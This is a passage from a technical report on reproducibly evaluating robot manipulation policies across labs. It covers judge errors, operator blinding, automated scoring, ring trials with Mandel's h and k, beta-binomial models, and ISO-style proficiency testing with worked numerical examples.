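Errors like these shrink the differences between policies. If a judge recognises a share r of successes and a share s of failures, a policy with a true success rate of p will have a measured rate of

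pr + (1 − p)(1 − s)

The measured gap between two policies' success rates is then r + s − 1 times the true gap, or 0.56 times with GPT-5's figures. Policies with true success rates of 80% and 40% would appear to succeed about 55% and 32% of the time. This assumes that the judge is equally accurate on both policies. The same arithmetic applies to human scorers who make mistakes.

A judge can also work better at one lab than at another. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) trained a judge that had a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on new videos of the SO-101 arm. Given one success and one failure from that arm, it ranked the success higher 99.3% of the time. It did so 89% of the time on videos from labs and robots absent from its training. The model Chen started from scored 90% on those videos, so the extra training seems not to have helped there. If several sites share a judge like this, differences in its accuracy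 between sites become part of the site effect.

### What blinding can and cannot prevent

Blinding keeps the operator or scorer from knowing which policy is running. In 2025, Yakefu and colleagues published a blinded protocol for comparing policies, which they had not yet run. The tester prepares the scene before software picks one of the policies at random, then supervises the rollout without knowing which one it is.

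Because the random choice comes after the tester has prepared the scene, the tester can't reserve favourable scenes for a preferred policy. Yakefu and colleagues conclude that the tester cannot alter the order of the policies. That is mostly right, but chance can still give one policy easier scenes. Running every policy from each scene avoids this. In *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026), operators do so in random order before moving on to the next scene, which also spreads changes in lighting, wear and attention across the policies. *Mulligan* also reshuffles the anonymous labels for every scene, so operators can't learn which label belongs to a weaker policy. *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026) adds rest breaks to limit fatigue.

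Teams should also decide what to exclude before they know the results. In *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026), operators ran five policies three times each on 28 layouts. The team excluded five more layouts before scoring because it could not restore them reliably, so the outcomes could not influence the choice. However, operators ran most of the rollouts for two policies in later sessions than those for the other three, and blinding does not protect against changes in the lab between sessions.

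A blinded operator can still favour easy scenes, which raises every policy's success rate and can hide real differences between policies. In the shirt-folding test, an operator who used only the three easy layouts would have given both policies a perfect score.

Operators may also recognise a policy by how it moves. On the laptop task, the policy G0.5 began to lower the lid in all 25 rollouts but failed to get it halfway down in 24. After a few rollouts, an operator could probably identify it without a label. Labs can check for this by asking operators to guess, before the outcome is clear, which of two policies is running. If they are right in 35 of 50 rollouts, the blinding has probably failed, since random guessing would do that well only about 0.3% of the time. A separate scorer who sees only the final image has fewer clues to the policy's identity but might miss a collision earlier in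 the rollout.

### Automating the operator's work

*AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) replaced most of the operator's work with software at stations with small WidowX arms. A vision-language model, fine-tuned on about 1,000 images of each scene, classifies each rollout as a success or failure. A separate reset policy, trained on 50 to 100 demonstrations, then puts the objects back. Another classifier checks the reset, and if several resets fail, the software messages a person. Zhou and colleagues used only success classifiers that were right, and reset policies that succeeded, more than 95% of the time. Setting up a new task took them less than five hours, including one to three hours of human work.

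One station ran about 850 rollouts of drawer tasks in 24 hours and needed human help three times. Zhou and colleagues compared automated and human-run evaluations of six policies on five tasks, with 50 rollouts for each combination. The average correlation between the two sets of success rates was 0.942, where 1 would mean they fell exactly on a rising straight line. This is strong, but correlation doesn't detect a constant bias, so it wouldn't change if the software added ten points to every policy's success rate.

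The software seems to have been slightly lenient. The automated and human counts were identical in 18 of the 30 combinations, although in ten of those both were zero. The automated count was higher in ten of the other 12. The largest discrepancy was on folding a cloth, where Open π0, an open-source reproduction of π0, succeeded 12 times in the automated evaluation, ranking second, and 3 times in the human-run one, ranking fourth. A gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time, but one such gap among 30 comparisons isn't very surprising.

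A failed reset can produce a false success. If the task is to put an eggplant in the sink and the eggplant is still there from the previous rollout, the classifier will report success even if the policy does nothing. Zhou and colleagues found three false successes in 50 rollouts of this task, which they attribute to failed resets. When policies take turns, one policy's success could therefore be counted again for the next policy.

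In Zhou and colleagues' round-the-clock evaluations, the motors overheated after about eight hours and success rates drifted, so the arms now rest for 20 minutes every six hours. The software also repeats any rollout in which a motor fails, which often happens because the arm has hit something hard. Nguyen and colleagues count a rollout as a failure if the operator stops it to prevent damage. A policy that slams into the table could therefore score much better in Zhou and colleagues' evaluations than in Nguyen and colleagues'.

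*ScaleEvals* (2026) avoids resets by letting each policy play with objects inside acrylic barriers. All policies start from the same scene and get the same amount of time. But without resets, a policy that handles objects poorly may make its later scenes harder.

Exact measurement doesn't eliminate borderline cases. *SPECOLA* (2026) describes two rollouts in which the robot left a pudding off-center in a basket. One met the benchmark's automatic threshold by 0.056 mm and the other missed it by 14.9 mm, so they received opposite labels although they looked much the same. Still, an automatic threshold gives the same measurement the same label at every site.

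### Training, rotation and double scoring

Many tasks still need human operators, and labs disagree about who should run the evaluations. Yakefu and colleagues found that the people who had collected the demonstrations came closer to a fair test than newcomers did. Kress-Gazit and colleagues advise against using demonstration collectors as evaluators, because they know how to arrange a scene so that the policy succeeds. The choice matters much less when operators must match the scene to a reference image, since this gives either group little freedom in arranging it.

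Operator training should cover when to stop a trial and how to score it, as well as how to place objects. A sensible test for new operators is to have them score recordings that already have agreed labels, including near misses such as the almost-closed laptop.

Labs should also have each operator run every policy equally often. Suppose operator 1 scores every policy 10 points too high and operator 2 scores every policy 10 points too low. If operator 1 runs only policy A and operator 2 runs only policy B, A gets a false advantage of 20 points. If each operator runs half of each policy's rollouts, the errors cancel. Kress-Gazit and colleagues suggest having the same person or group do all the evaluations. That also keeps the comparison fair, but the scores then reflect one group's habits, and a benchmark with many sites can't rely on a single group. With enough operators, a statistical model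 can treat each operator's rollouts as a cluster and estimate how much scores vary between operators.

In double scoring, two people judge the same recording without knowing the policy or each other's answer, and a third person settles any disagreement. Double scoring a random sample of rollouts is enough to estimate how often scorers disagree. If they disagree on 10 of 100 rollouts, the 95% Wilson interval for the disagreement rate is about 6% to 17%.

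Scorers at one lab may share a lenient reading of a criterion, so the second scorer should sometimes come from another site. If two labs exchange recordings, they can find out how much of the difference between their success rates comes from scoring. Some disagreements will come from the camera angle, because a person watching the video may not be able to tell whether a laptop lid is fully shut, which a person next to the robot can check.

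## Measuring site-to-site variation with a ring trial

In a ring trial, all the laboratories measure the same item by the same written method, so differences between their results show how much a result depends on which laboratory measured it. For example, a buyer and a seller who both test a shipment need to know how far apart their results can be when neither has made a mistake.

Two standards set out the usual design: the International Organization for Standardization's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (ISO 5725-2, 2025) and ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Conducting an Interlaboratory Study* (E691, 2023). Each laboratory measures the same item several times in quick succession, with one operator and one set of equipment. The scatter within laboratories measures repeatability. If the laboratories' averages vary more than that scatter can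 explain, the excess measures the differences between laboratories.

### A frozen policy as the test item

In a robot ring trial, the item is a frozen policy and the instrument is a station together with its operator. Chemists have to make sure that every laboratory receives the same sample. ASTM tells organisers to make the material as uniform as possible, prepare at least 10% more than they need, and allocate specimens at random. A policy's weights, the numbers set by training, are easier to distribute because they are a computer file, and a checksum confirms that each site has an exact copy.

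The rest of the test is harder to copy exactly. Two cups from different shops differ in weight and friction, so organisers should buy all the objects in one batch and assign them to sites at random. Organisers also need spares, because cloth softens and cardboard dents. A slower computer or a network connection delays the robot's actions, with the effects described earlier. Many policies also start from random numbers when they generate actions, so the same weights and camera image can produce different movements.

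Organisers therefore have to decide whether the computer is part of the item or part of the instrument. If they ship the same computer to every site, the trial measures differences between stations and operators. If each site uses its own, the trial also measures differences in computing speed. This second design is more realistic for a benchmark whose users will run policies on whatever computers they have.

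The written method needs testing before the ring trial begins. ASTM recommends a ruggedness test, in which one laboratory deliberately varies the conditions to learn how tightly the method must control them. Huang and colleagues in effect ran one when they moved a wrist camera by 2 cm, and π0.5 lost most of its successes. A method that allows a 2 cm error in the wrist camera's position therefore isn't ready for a ring trial.

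The next step is a pilot run with one or two items. ASTM stresses this step, warning that many ring trials have turned out to be essentially worthless because the laboratories were unfamiliar with the method. A pilot run is also meant to find and fix gaps in the instructions. When Ahn and colleagues had two groups build the same robot hand from written instructions, without visiting each other, the builders occasionally had to ask for clarification by email, and the answers went into the instructions.

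ASTM calls for qualified laboratories working under normal conditions and advises against restricting the study to exceptional ones. If only a benchmark's developers and their closest collaborators take part, the trial will probably understate how much results vary among other laboratories.

ASTM also calls for at least three items that span the range of results. For robots, these could be a weak, a middling and a strong policy. Testing several policies shows whether a site shifts all their scores in the same direction. If a site scores the weak policy well above the other sites' average for that policy, and the strong policy well below theirs, it may have a policy-by-site interaction and needs investigating.

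If each site in the basic design uses only one station and one operator, the results can't show whether a difference came from the site, the station or the operator. Separating these effects requires a nested design, with several stations at each site and several operators at each station. Other parts of the ISO 5725 series cover such designs.

### From success counts to limits

A ring trial has to specify which number's precision it is measuring. ASTM applies precision only to test results, which are the final figures a laboratory reports, and not to observations. A single rollout is an observation, while a success rate over 25 rollouts is a test result. Precision can vary widely depending on which figure is reported. In the repeated rounds of *RoboDojo*, the standard deviation was 1.2 points for an overall success rate but 15.3 points for the most variable task.

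E691 covers methods that yield a number, but it allows users to score a success as 1 and a failure as 0 and then average the scores. Wilrich (2010), in *The determination of precision of qualitative measurement methods by interlaboratory experiments*, applied the ISO approach to yes-or-no results in this way. Suppose L sites each run n rollouts, site i has a success rate of pᵢ, and the average of these rates is p̄. The variance of a single rollout within a site, called the repeatability variance, is

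s_r² = n/(n − 1) × the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over the sites

The between-laboratory variance is

s_L² = Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²/(L − 1) − s_r²/n

The first term on the right is the variance of the sites' success rates. These would differ somewhat by luck even if all sites were identical, so the formula subtracts s_r²/n, the variance that luck adds to an average of n rollouts. The subtraction can give a negative number when the sites agree closely, and ASTM then sets s_L² to zero. The reproducibility variance is the sum of the two parts:

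s_R² = s_r² + s_L²

These formulas give the variances for one rollout. For a success rate over n rollouts, the repeatability variance is s_r²/n and the reproducibility variance is s_L² + s_r²/n.

In this invented example, eight sites each run the same frozen policy on the same task for 25 rollouts. The last column shows how unusual each site is, using a measure explained below.

| Site | Successes in 25 | Success rate | Mandel's h |
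|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 80% | 1.15 |
| 2 | 18 | 72% | 0.58 |
| 3 | 17 | 68% | 0.29 |
| 4 | 16 | 64% | 0.00 |
| 5 | 15 | 60% | −0.29 |
| 6 | 19 | 76% | 0.87 |
| 7 | 9 | 36% | −2.02 |
| 8 | 14 | 56% | −0.58 |

The average success rate is 64%. The average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is 0.2136, so s_r² is 0.2136 × 25/24 = 0.2225. The variance of the eight success rates is 0.0192, and chance accounts for 0.2225/25 = 0.0089 of it. The remaining 0.0103 is s_L², which gives a between-site standard deviation of about 10 percentage points.

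Both standards use limits for judging whether two results disagree, because standard deviations are hard to apply to that question. Two results from the same laboratory should differ by no more than the repeatability limit about 95% of the time. The reproducibility limit is the equivalent for results from two different laboratories. Each limit is 2.8 times the corresponding standard deviation. This factor is 1.96 × √2, rounded, because the difference between two independent results has a standard deviation √2 times that of one result, and 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre.

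For success rates over 25 rollouts, the repeatability limit is 2.8 × √0.0089, or about 26 points, and the reproducibility limit is 2.8 × √0.0192, or about 39 points. Suppose one lab reports that its policy succeeded in 76% of 25 rollouts, and another lab reports 44% for a rival policy on the same task. This 32-point gap doesn't establish that the first policy is better, because it is within the reproducibility limit, so two labs testing the same policy could differ by that much. The gap does exceed the repeatability limit, so it would look like a real difference between the policies if chance were the only source of variation.

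More rollouts at each site reduce only the variance due to chance. If the between-site standard deviation were 10 points, the reproducibility limit would still be about 28 points even with unlimited rollouts.

The estimate of 10 points is very uncertain because it depends on only eight sites. If the sites' success rates follow a normal distribution, a 95% interval for the between-site standard deviation runs from zero to about 27 points. ASTM would not start a ring trial with fewer than eight laboratories, since at least six must produce acceptable results.

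### Whether the sites differ, and what to do about site 7

A chi-squared test checks whether luck alone could explain the spread. It adds up the squared distances of the sites' success rates from the average and divides by the variance that luck would produce:

χ² = n Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² / (p̄(1 − p̄))

In the example, this is 25 × 0.1344/0.2304, or about 14.6. With eight sites there are seven degrees of freedom, and if the sites did not differ, a value at least this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. That is some, but not strong, evidence that the sites differ.

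Most of it comes from site 7. Mandel's h is a site's difference from the average divided by the standard deviation of all the sites' averages. For site 7, this is −28/13.9, or about −2.0. The ISO standard judges h at the 5% and 1% significance levels, as *Critical values of Mandel's h and k* (Wilrich, 2013) explains. With eight laboratories, the critical values are about 1.75 and 2.06 in either direction, so site 7 is flagged at 5% but not at 1%. ASTM uses a stricter level of 0.5%, because in its experience 1% flags too many results and 0.1% too few. The critical value is then 2.15, so site 7 would not be flagged.

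The critical values apply to a site chosen before anyone has seen the results. With eight sites, at least one will exceed the 5% value by chance nearly 40% of the time. The probability that some site will be as extreme as site 7 by chance is about 11%.

A companion statistic, Mandel's k, compares the scatter of one laboratory's repeated results with the typical scatter within laboratories. It is of little use here because the success rate determines the scatter of successes and failures, and site 7's k is an ordinary 1.04. Splitting the rollouts into batches makes k more useful. If site 7's successes in five batches of five were 5, 4, 0, 0 and 0, the batches would vary far more than expected by chance, and something would probably have changed after the tenth rollout.

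Dropping site 7 would change the trial's result from a sizeable site effect to none at all. The other seven sites average 68%, and their chi-squared value is 5.1 on six degrees of freedom, which chance alone would exceed about half the time. The estimate of s_L² for these sites is slightly negative, so it is set to zero, and the limit for comparing two labs falls from 39 points to 26.

Organisers should investigate before they exclude any results. ASTM tells them to look first for clerical errors, such as mislabelled samples and faulty calculations, and then for departures from the written method, using each laboratory's log of unusual events. It also tells them to check suspected errors with the laboratory rather than assume them.

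In a worked example in E691, eight laboratories measured glucose in blood serum, taking three readings for each of five samples. For one sample, laboratory 4 reported 138.50, 148.30 and 135.69. Its h was 2.14, just below the critical value of 2.15, but its k was 2.41, well above the critical value of 2.06. The final table includes a corrected result, and the change in the average implies that 148.30 became 138.30. The one wrong digit had raised the reproducibility standard deviation for that sample from 2.15 to 3.48. Laboratory 2 also had a k above the critical value, for a different sample, but its readings are still in the final figures.

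At site 7, the organisers could confirm the policy's checksum, compare camera images with the reference images, and ask another site to score the recordings again. They could also replay a fixed series of commands on the arm, as Lee and colleagues did to compare two Franka arms. If they find that the wrist camera slipped outside the method's tolerance, they can reasonably fix it and repeat all 25 rollouts. If they find no fault, the result should stay, because other labs will also have unexplained bad weeks and the reproducibility limit is supposed to cover them.

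The same rules should apply to surprisingly good results. If organisers recheck only the low-scoring sites, they will catch a loose camera but miss a lenient scorer, and the average will be too high.

### Statistics for successes and failures

The usual ring-trial model assumes that repeated results scatter equally in every laboratory. When each rollout either succeeds or fails, the scatter depends on the success rate p, because a single rollout has a variance of p(1 − p). Over 25 rollouts, chance variation in the measured success rate has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points if the true rate is 50%, but only about 4 points if it is 96%. A site can therefore appear more than twice as repeatable as another only because it tested a better policy.

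Site effects are also harder to detect when a policy's success rate is near 0% or 100%. A policy that almost always fails will do so at both careful and careless sites, so a ring trial that used only that policy would show excellent agreement even if the sites differed in how carefully they ran their evaluations.

*Precision for binary measurement methods and results under beta-binomial distributions* (Takeshita and Suzuki, 2020) shows that the reproducibility variance of a single rollout is p(1 − p), where p is the average success rate over all sites. For an average of 64%, the variance is 0.23 whether every site has a true rate of 64% or the policy always succeeds at 64% of sites and always fails at the rest. The useful quantity is the share of this variance that comes from differences between sites. In the example, that share is about 4% for a single rollout but 54% for success rates over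 25 rollouts, because averaging removes most of the chance variation within each site but none of the variation between sites.

The formula for luck can also be wrong. It is only valid if every rollout at a site has the same chance of success, but many benchmarks use a fixed set of scenes that differ in difficulty. If a policy always succeeds on 15 of 25 scenes and always fails on the other ten, every repetition gives exactly 60%, but the formula gives a standard deviation of about 10 points. The calculation of s_L² then subtracts too much and can hide a real difference between sites. Organisers can measure the luck scene by scene if they repeat each scene at each site.

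Takeshita and Suzuki note that the chi-squared test needs at least five expected successes and five expected failures at each laboratory. The eight-site example meets this requirement, with 16 expected successes and 9 expected failures per site. Ten rollouts per site would be too few for a policy with a 90% success rate, because each site would have only one expected failure.

One of their examples falls far short of this requirement. Ten laboratories each tested five samples for the bacterium *Listeria monocytogenes*. Eight laboratories detected it in all five samples, and two detected it in three, so the expected number of misses per laboratory was 0.4. An exact calculation is better here, and it shows that four misses falling at random among the 50 tests would cluster in a few laboratories at least this strongly about 4% of the time. The chi-squared test happens to give nearly the same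 answer, but nobody could have relied on that beforehand.

Takeshita and Suzuki propose a beta-binomial model, which accounts for both the changing variance and the differences between sites. Each site's true success rate comes from a beta distribution, whose shape between 0% and 100% depends on two parameters, a and b. The number of successes at that site then follows a binomial distribution with that rate. The average success rate is a/(a + b), and a + b equals s_r²/s_L², so a large sum means the sites are similar.

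For the eight sites, a + b is about 21.6, which makes a about 13.8 and b about 7.8. Under this model, about 95% of sites would have true success rates between 43% and 82%. The model also gives a better estimate for each site, (a + xᵢ)/(a + b + n), where xᵢ is the number of successes. For site 7, this is (13.8 + 9)/(21.6 + 25), or 49%. This is well above the observed 36% because a result that low is probably due partly to bad luck. The intervals in the 2020 paper are unreliable because its formulas for estimating a and b invert the ratio s_r²/s_L², and its derivation of the intervals reverses the signs of the exponents in the beta distribution.

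Chemists also have methods that account for difficulty. AOAC International, which validates chemical and microbiological tests, uses the probability of detection, the share of positive results at a given concentration. Plotting this probability against concentration shows where a test becomes reliable, and subtracting one test's probability from another's compares the two. A robot's success rate is the same kind of quantity, with task difficulty in place of concentration.

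In the technical specification ISO/TS 27878, ISO (2023) instead measures how much the level of detection, the lowest amount of a substance that a test can reliably find, varies between laboratories. A robot version could use coasters of several sizes. Each site would find the size at which the policy places the cup correctly half the time, and the sites would compare these sizes in centimetres. A site effect would change this size even for a very good policy, whose success rate on an ordinary coaster might be near 100% at every site. However, every site would need rollouts at several sizes, and many tasks have no single scale of difficulty. The 1-to-10 ratings that operators gave in Nguyen and colleagues' benchmark wouldn't work, because the ratings may vary between sites.

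### Ring trials of robots

Robotics already has some experience with interlaboratory tests, mostly outside policy evaluation. Factories where people work next to unfenced robots measure the force and pressure of a collision with a sensor that imitates the human body. *Analysis of Interlaboratory Safety Related Tests* (Scibilia, Valori et al., 2021) compared such measurements between laboratories because the exact procedure was unclear to the companies that had to follow it. According to the review *Assessing Safety in Physical Human–Robot Interaction in Industrial Settings* (Samarathunga, Valori et al., 2025), the discrepancies came mainly from sensor stiffness, the robots' controllers and the test setups.

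Samarathunga and colleagues also describe a comparison of three widely used force sensors on a test machine, in which the peak force varied by 5% on average. Softer padding and looser mountings made the differences larger. Different robots and operators add further variation. In *Proficiency Testing for Contact Force Evaluation in Collaborative Robot Systems*, Rathmair, Haspl and Hofbaur (2021) proposed three rounds of interlaboratory comparisons to bring the laboratories' results closer together.

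The International Electrotechnical Commission has published the documents needed to run a ring trial of robot vacuum cleaners, namely a standard method for testing them (IEC, 2020) and a guide to ring trials of household appliances (IEC, 2021). The guide covers choosing laboratories, transporting the product and visiting the laboratories, and it works through an example with Mandel's h and k. A vacuum cleaner is easier to test this way than a policy in one respect, because the same physical robot can travel from one laboratory to the next, although it can wear out or get damaged on the way.

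Tani and colleagues came closer to a ring trial of a robot's software. They also measured the robots' heading in the lane-following runs in Zurich and Chicago described earlier. The standard deviation of the heading was 3.9° over the two laboratories' 12 runs, compared with 2.8° over nine runs of a single robot in one place. Measurements in centimetres and degrees suit the standard formulas better than counts of successes and failures do, and they can reveal a site effect even when every robot completes the course.

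The standard deviation of the sideways position was 2.5 cm over those 12 runs but only 1.3 cm for the single robot. If the runs within each laboratory varied as little as that robot's, the average positions in Zurich and Chicago must have been about 4 cm apart, although Tani and colleagues describe the two laboratories' results as similar. Each laboratory used its own robot, so a difference between the robots would look the same as a difference between the sites.

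The best documented example with learned policies is the second station that Huang and colleagues built. They followed much of the ring-trial procedure, testing four policies with a written method and the same design of light box, cameras and arm, and having someone with no experience of the benchmark assemble the station. The policies attempted the ten standard tasks, whose results appeared earlier, and eight tasks under conditions absent from their training data, for a total of 360 rollouts at the second station.

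| Station | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tasks, original | 21% | 29% | 32% | 53% |
| Standard tasks, copy | 22% | 28% | 32% | 54% |
| Unfamiliar conditions, original | 8% | 27% | 30% | 39% |
| Unfamiliar conditions, copy | 10% | 25% | 33% | 38% |

None of the eight differences exceeds three points. If each rollout were an independent draw at the policy's overall success rate, eight differences this small would arise far less than 1% of the time. The most likely reason they are so small is that the rollouts cover a fixed set of tasks, some of which a policy nearly always completes or nearly always fails, so the totals vary less than they would with independent draws. Chance may account for the rest of the agreement.

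The policies also span a useful range of success rates, and both stations ranked them in the same order on both sets of tasks. This is encouraging evidence that a newcomer can reproduce the setup from instructions, but weak evidence about how much a larger group of sites would vary. With two sites, a 95% interval for the standard deviation of site averages runs from about 0.45 to 32 times the estimate. Even if site effects had a standard deviation of 10 points, as in the invented example, they would differ by less than two points in about one pair of sites in nine.

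## Checking each site with proficiency tests

A ring trial estimates how much results vary between sites. Benchmark organisers also need to know whether each site is working properly, which a proficiency test checks. An organiser gives all the sites the same item, compares each result with an accepted value, and repeats the exercise regularly. ISO/IEC 17043 (ISO, 2023), the standard for organisations that run such tests, distinguishes them from studies that evaluate a method. Organisers of those studies must establish beforehand that the laboratories are competent, whereas a proficiency test provides evidence about whether they are.

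In the invented ring trial, site 7's success rate of 36% stays in the data if nobody finds a fault. In a proficiency test, a site with a result that low would look for the cause, fix it and take part in another round.

### How a round works

Organisers first write a plan. ISO requires it to cover who can take part, the likely sources of error, the statistical analysis, and what to do about damaged items or suspected collusion. Organisers may pay other companies to make the items, but they must design the scheme and judge the results themselves.

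The organisers then check that the items are alike and stay the same during the round. ISO 13528 gives the statistics for both checks. Its current edition (ISO, 2022) is a minor revision of the 2015 edition, which includes an example of a test for arsenic in chocolate. The organisers of that test made 1,000 vials and measured ten of them twice each. The arsenic content varied between vials with a standard deviation of about 0.3% of the average. To check stability, they kept two more vials at 60°C for the six weeks of the round, and these measured 3.5% higher than the first ten. ISO sets the limit for both checks at 0.3σ, where σ is the standard deviation for proficiency assessment, the spread expected among competent laboratories. Here σ was 15% of the average, so the limit was 4.5% and the vials passed both checks.

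Copies of a policy file are identical, so in a robot scheme only the objects need checking. Checking them with rollouts would take a great many. If σ is 10 percentage points and the policy succeeds about 64% of the time, ISO's advice on precision implies at least 93 rollouts per measurement, or 1,860 to measure ten kits of objects twice. Organisers can weigh and measure the objects instead. ISO allows this when one property is a good guide to the others, as when soil samples are checked for moisture although the laboratories will be measuring toxic metals, an example ISO itself gives.

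The next step is to settle the assigned value, which is the accepted result for the item. Chemists can sometimes calculate it, for example by adding a weighed amount of a substance to a clean material. A policy's success rate can't be calculated this way, so either a group of expert sites or the participating sites themselves must measure it. The value also depends on the written method. The first edition of ISO 13528 (ISO, 2005) compares sieves with round and square holes, which can give different particle sizes although neither is wrong. Likewise, a policy can have different success rates under 20-second and 60-second time limits.

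Organisers also have to choose σ. They can divide the largest error they can tolerate by three, so a tolerance of 30 points gives a σ of 10, or they can use the spread found in an earlier ring trial. They can also use the spread of the current round, but if all the sites are careless, that spread is wide and most of them still get acceptable scores.

Each site's score is the distance of its result x from the assigned value X, in units of σ:

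z = (x − X)/σ

A z-score between −2 and 2 is acceptable. A score beyond ±2 is a warning signal, and a score at or beyond ±3 is an action signal, which calls for corrective action. If competent sites' results follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, about 5% of their scores fall beyond ±2 and about 0.3% beyond ±3. With an assigned value of 64% and a σ of 10 points, a site that measures 42% has a z-score of −2.2, which is a warning signal.

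Some signals will be false alarms. If 20 competent sites each test three policies, about three of the 60 scores will be warnings by chance, and there is roughly a 15% chance of at least one action signal. ISO's 2005 edition therefore forbids using these limits to declare a laboratory unfit. A laboratory with an action signal should check that its staff follow the procedure, recalibrate or replace suspect equipment, or compare its staff and equipment with another laboratory's. It then takes part in further rounds to see whether the correction worked. Benchmark organizers who want to suspend failing sites need a separate rule, such as two action signals in a row, and should announce it in advance.

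### When the sites supply the assigned value

A few bad results can distort an assigned value calculated from the participants' results. ISO generally prefers robust statistics, which limit the influence of extreme results without discarding them. In the ring-trial example, the eight success rates have a median of 66%, and their distances from it have a median of 8 points. Algorithm A, one of ISO's robust methods, multiplies those 8 points by 1.483 to estimate a standard deviation of 11.9 points. If a result is more than 1.5 standard deviations from the median, the algorithm moves it to that boundary, so site 7's 36% becomes 48.2%.

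The algorithm then averages the adjusted results and recalculates their standard deviation, multiplying it by 1.134 because pulling in extreme results shrinks it. It repeats these steps until the figures stop changing. The robust mean is 65.3%, compared with an ordinary mean of 64%, and the robust standard deviation is 12.5 points, compared with an ordinary one of 13.9.

Robust methods matter more when the errors are larger. ISO gives the results of 34 laboratories that measured the herbicide atrazine in drinking water. The robust mean was 0.257, but two laboratories reported 0.040 and 0.055. These two results and one very high one barely changed the average, but they helped to raise the standard deviation to 0.067, compared with a robust value of 0.040. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the laboratory that reported 0.055, about a fifth of the typical result, would have had a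 z-score of −2.9 and received only a warning. With the robust values, its z-score is −5.1.

An assigned value from a small group is also uncertain. ISO estimates its standard uncertainty, u, as 1.25 times the robust standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of sites. For the eight sites, this is 1.25 × 12.5/√8, or 5.5 points. ISO treats the uncertainty as negligible only if it is below 0.3σ, which is 3 points here. Otherwise, organisers can include it in the score:

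z′ = (x − X)/√(σ² + u²)

Site 7's z-score is −2.9, and its z′-score is −2.6. With the same spread of results, the scheme would need 28 sites to bring the uncertainty below 3 points.

Neither a robust mean nor a z′-score helps if most sites share a fault. Suppose a policy succeeds 64% of the time when sites follow the written method, but 14 of 20 sites have installed a driver update that delays the arm. Those 14 sites measure about 40%, so the median is also about 40%. The six sites without the fault have z-scores of about +2.4 and get warnings, while the 14 faulty sites pass. Because the faulty sites agree closely, the assigned value also looks precise. ISO warns that a consensus can be biased in this way and that the calculated uncertainty will not reflect the bias.

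The remedy is to compare the consensus with an independent value and investigate if the gap exceeds twice its standard uncertainty. If expert sites had measured 64% with an uncertainty of 3 points, and the consensus was 40% with an uncertainty of 2, the gap would be 24 points and its uncertainty √(3² + 2²), or 3.6. A gap that large would call for investigation. A frozen policy also allows comparison with earlier rounds. If nearly every site's score falls by 24 points between March and June, a shared change is a far more likely cause than 14 separate faults.

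### How many rollouts a round needs

The 2005 edition of ISO 13528 has a rule for how often each laboratory should repeat its measurement. Chance variation in a laboratory's average should be at most 0.3σ, so that it adds less than a tenth to the variance of the scores. For a policy with a success rate near 64%, one rollout has a standard deviation of √(0.64 × 0.36), or 48 points. With a σ of 10 points, the rule requires

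48/√n ≤ 3

so n must be at least 256. The current edition has no clause on the number of repeated measurements, although it keeps 0.3σ as the limit for differences between items, changes over time and uncertainty in the assigned value. The figure of 256 is therefore a sensible target but not a current requirement.

Using far fewer rollouts makes the z-scores erratic. Suppose competent sites' true success rates have a standard deviation of 10 points. With 256 rollouts each, about 5.5% of these sites will get a z-score beyond ±2. With 25 rollouts each, about 15% will. ISO points out that a laboratory in this position may have a large error in one round and none in the next, which makes the cause hard to find.

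If each rollout takes three minutes including the reset, 256 rollouts take almost 13 hours. Zhou and colleagues' automated station would take about seven hours. A σ of 10 points is lenient, since a site can be 20 points off without getting a warning. Halving σ would quadruple the number of rollouts needed to 1,024.

Fixed scenes can reduce the number of rollouts needed. If a policy succeeds 95% of the time on half of the scenes and 33% on the other half, its average is still 64%, but 150 rollouts divided equally between the scenes are enough. This works only if the sites can reproduce the scenes accurately. Scenes on which the policy always succeeds or always fails add no chance variation, but they may not reveal a site's faults either.

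### A scheme for robot sites

A practical scheme could use four reference policies, with 64 rollouts of each per round. The average of a site's four deviations from the assigned values would have a chance error of about 3 points, the same as with 256 rollouts of one policy. Each policy's success rate would have a chance error of about 6 points, so organisers should treat a single low score with caution. They should still report all four results, because ISO warns that averaging scores for different measurements can conceal a problem with one of them.

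The policies should have middling success rates. A policy that succeeds 95% of the time needs only 53 rollouts for a chance error of 3 percentage points, but a fault lowers its success rate less. If a fault reduced the log-odds of success by 0.45 for every policy, a 64% success rate would fall by 11 points and a 95% rate by less than 3.

Each site would get a standard kit of objects, similar to those the ManipulationNet benchmark supplies. It would also get a sealed file with the starting scenes and the order of the policies, which would open only when the session starts so that operators can't practise on the scenes. The station would upload video of every rollout directly to the organisers, who would have people from other sites rescore a sample.

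A separate test could check the scoring by sending every site the same recordings, so that differences between robots don't affect the results. ISO's guidance for tests without numerical results suggests having a panel of experts agree on the right answers and dropping any item they can't agree on.

Expert sites could supply the assigned values. If five sites each ran 256 rollouts of each policy, with a between-site standard deviation of 10 points, the uncertainty of each assigned value would be about 4.7 points. That exceeds the 3-point limit, but z′-scores would be only about 9% smaller than z-scores.

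Reference policies will need replacing as robots and software change. To continue the series, expert sites can run the old and new policies in the same session and assign the new policy the old policy's value plus the average difference between their scores, as chemists do when they compare a new material with a certified one. The new value will be wrong to the extent that the difference between the policies varies from site to site.

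### Separating a site shift from chance

A Youden plot compares a laboratory's results on two similar items to show whether its errors have a common cause. Each site is a point, with its z-score for one policy on the horizontal axis and its z-score for the other on the vertical axis. The invented results below are for policies P and Q, which have assigned values of 64% and 60%. Each site ran 256 rollouts of each policy, and σ is 10 points.

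| Site | Policy P | z for P | Policy Q | z for Q | Position on the plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 43% | −2.1 | 41% | −1.9 | Lower left |
| B | 66% | +0.2 | 57% | −0.3 | Near the centre |
| C | 81% | +1.7 | 39% | −2.1 | Lower right |
| D | 80% | +1.6 | 77% | +1.7 | Upper right |

Site A seems to lower both policies' success rates by about 20 points, possibly because of a slippery table or a strict scorer. Site D seems to raise both. Its z-scores are acceptable, but the shift is about five times the chance error, so the organisers should rescore its videos to check for leniency. Site C raises one policy's success rate and lowers the other's, which indicates a policy-by-site interaction.

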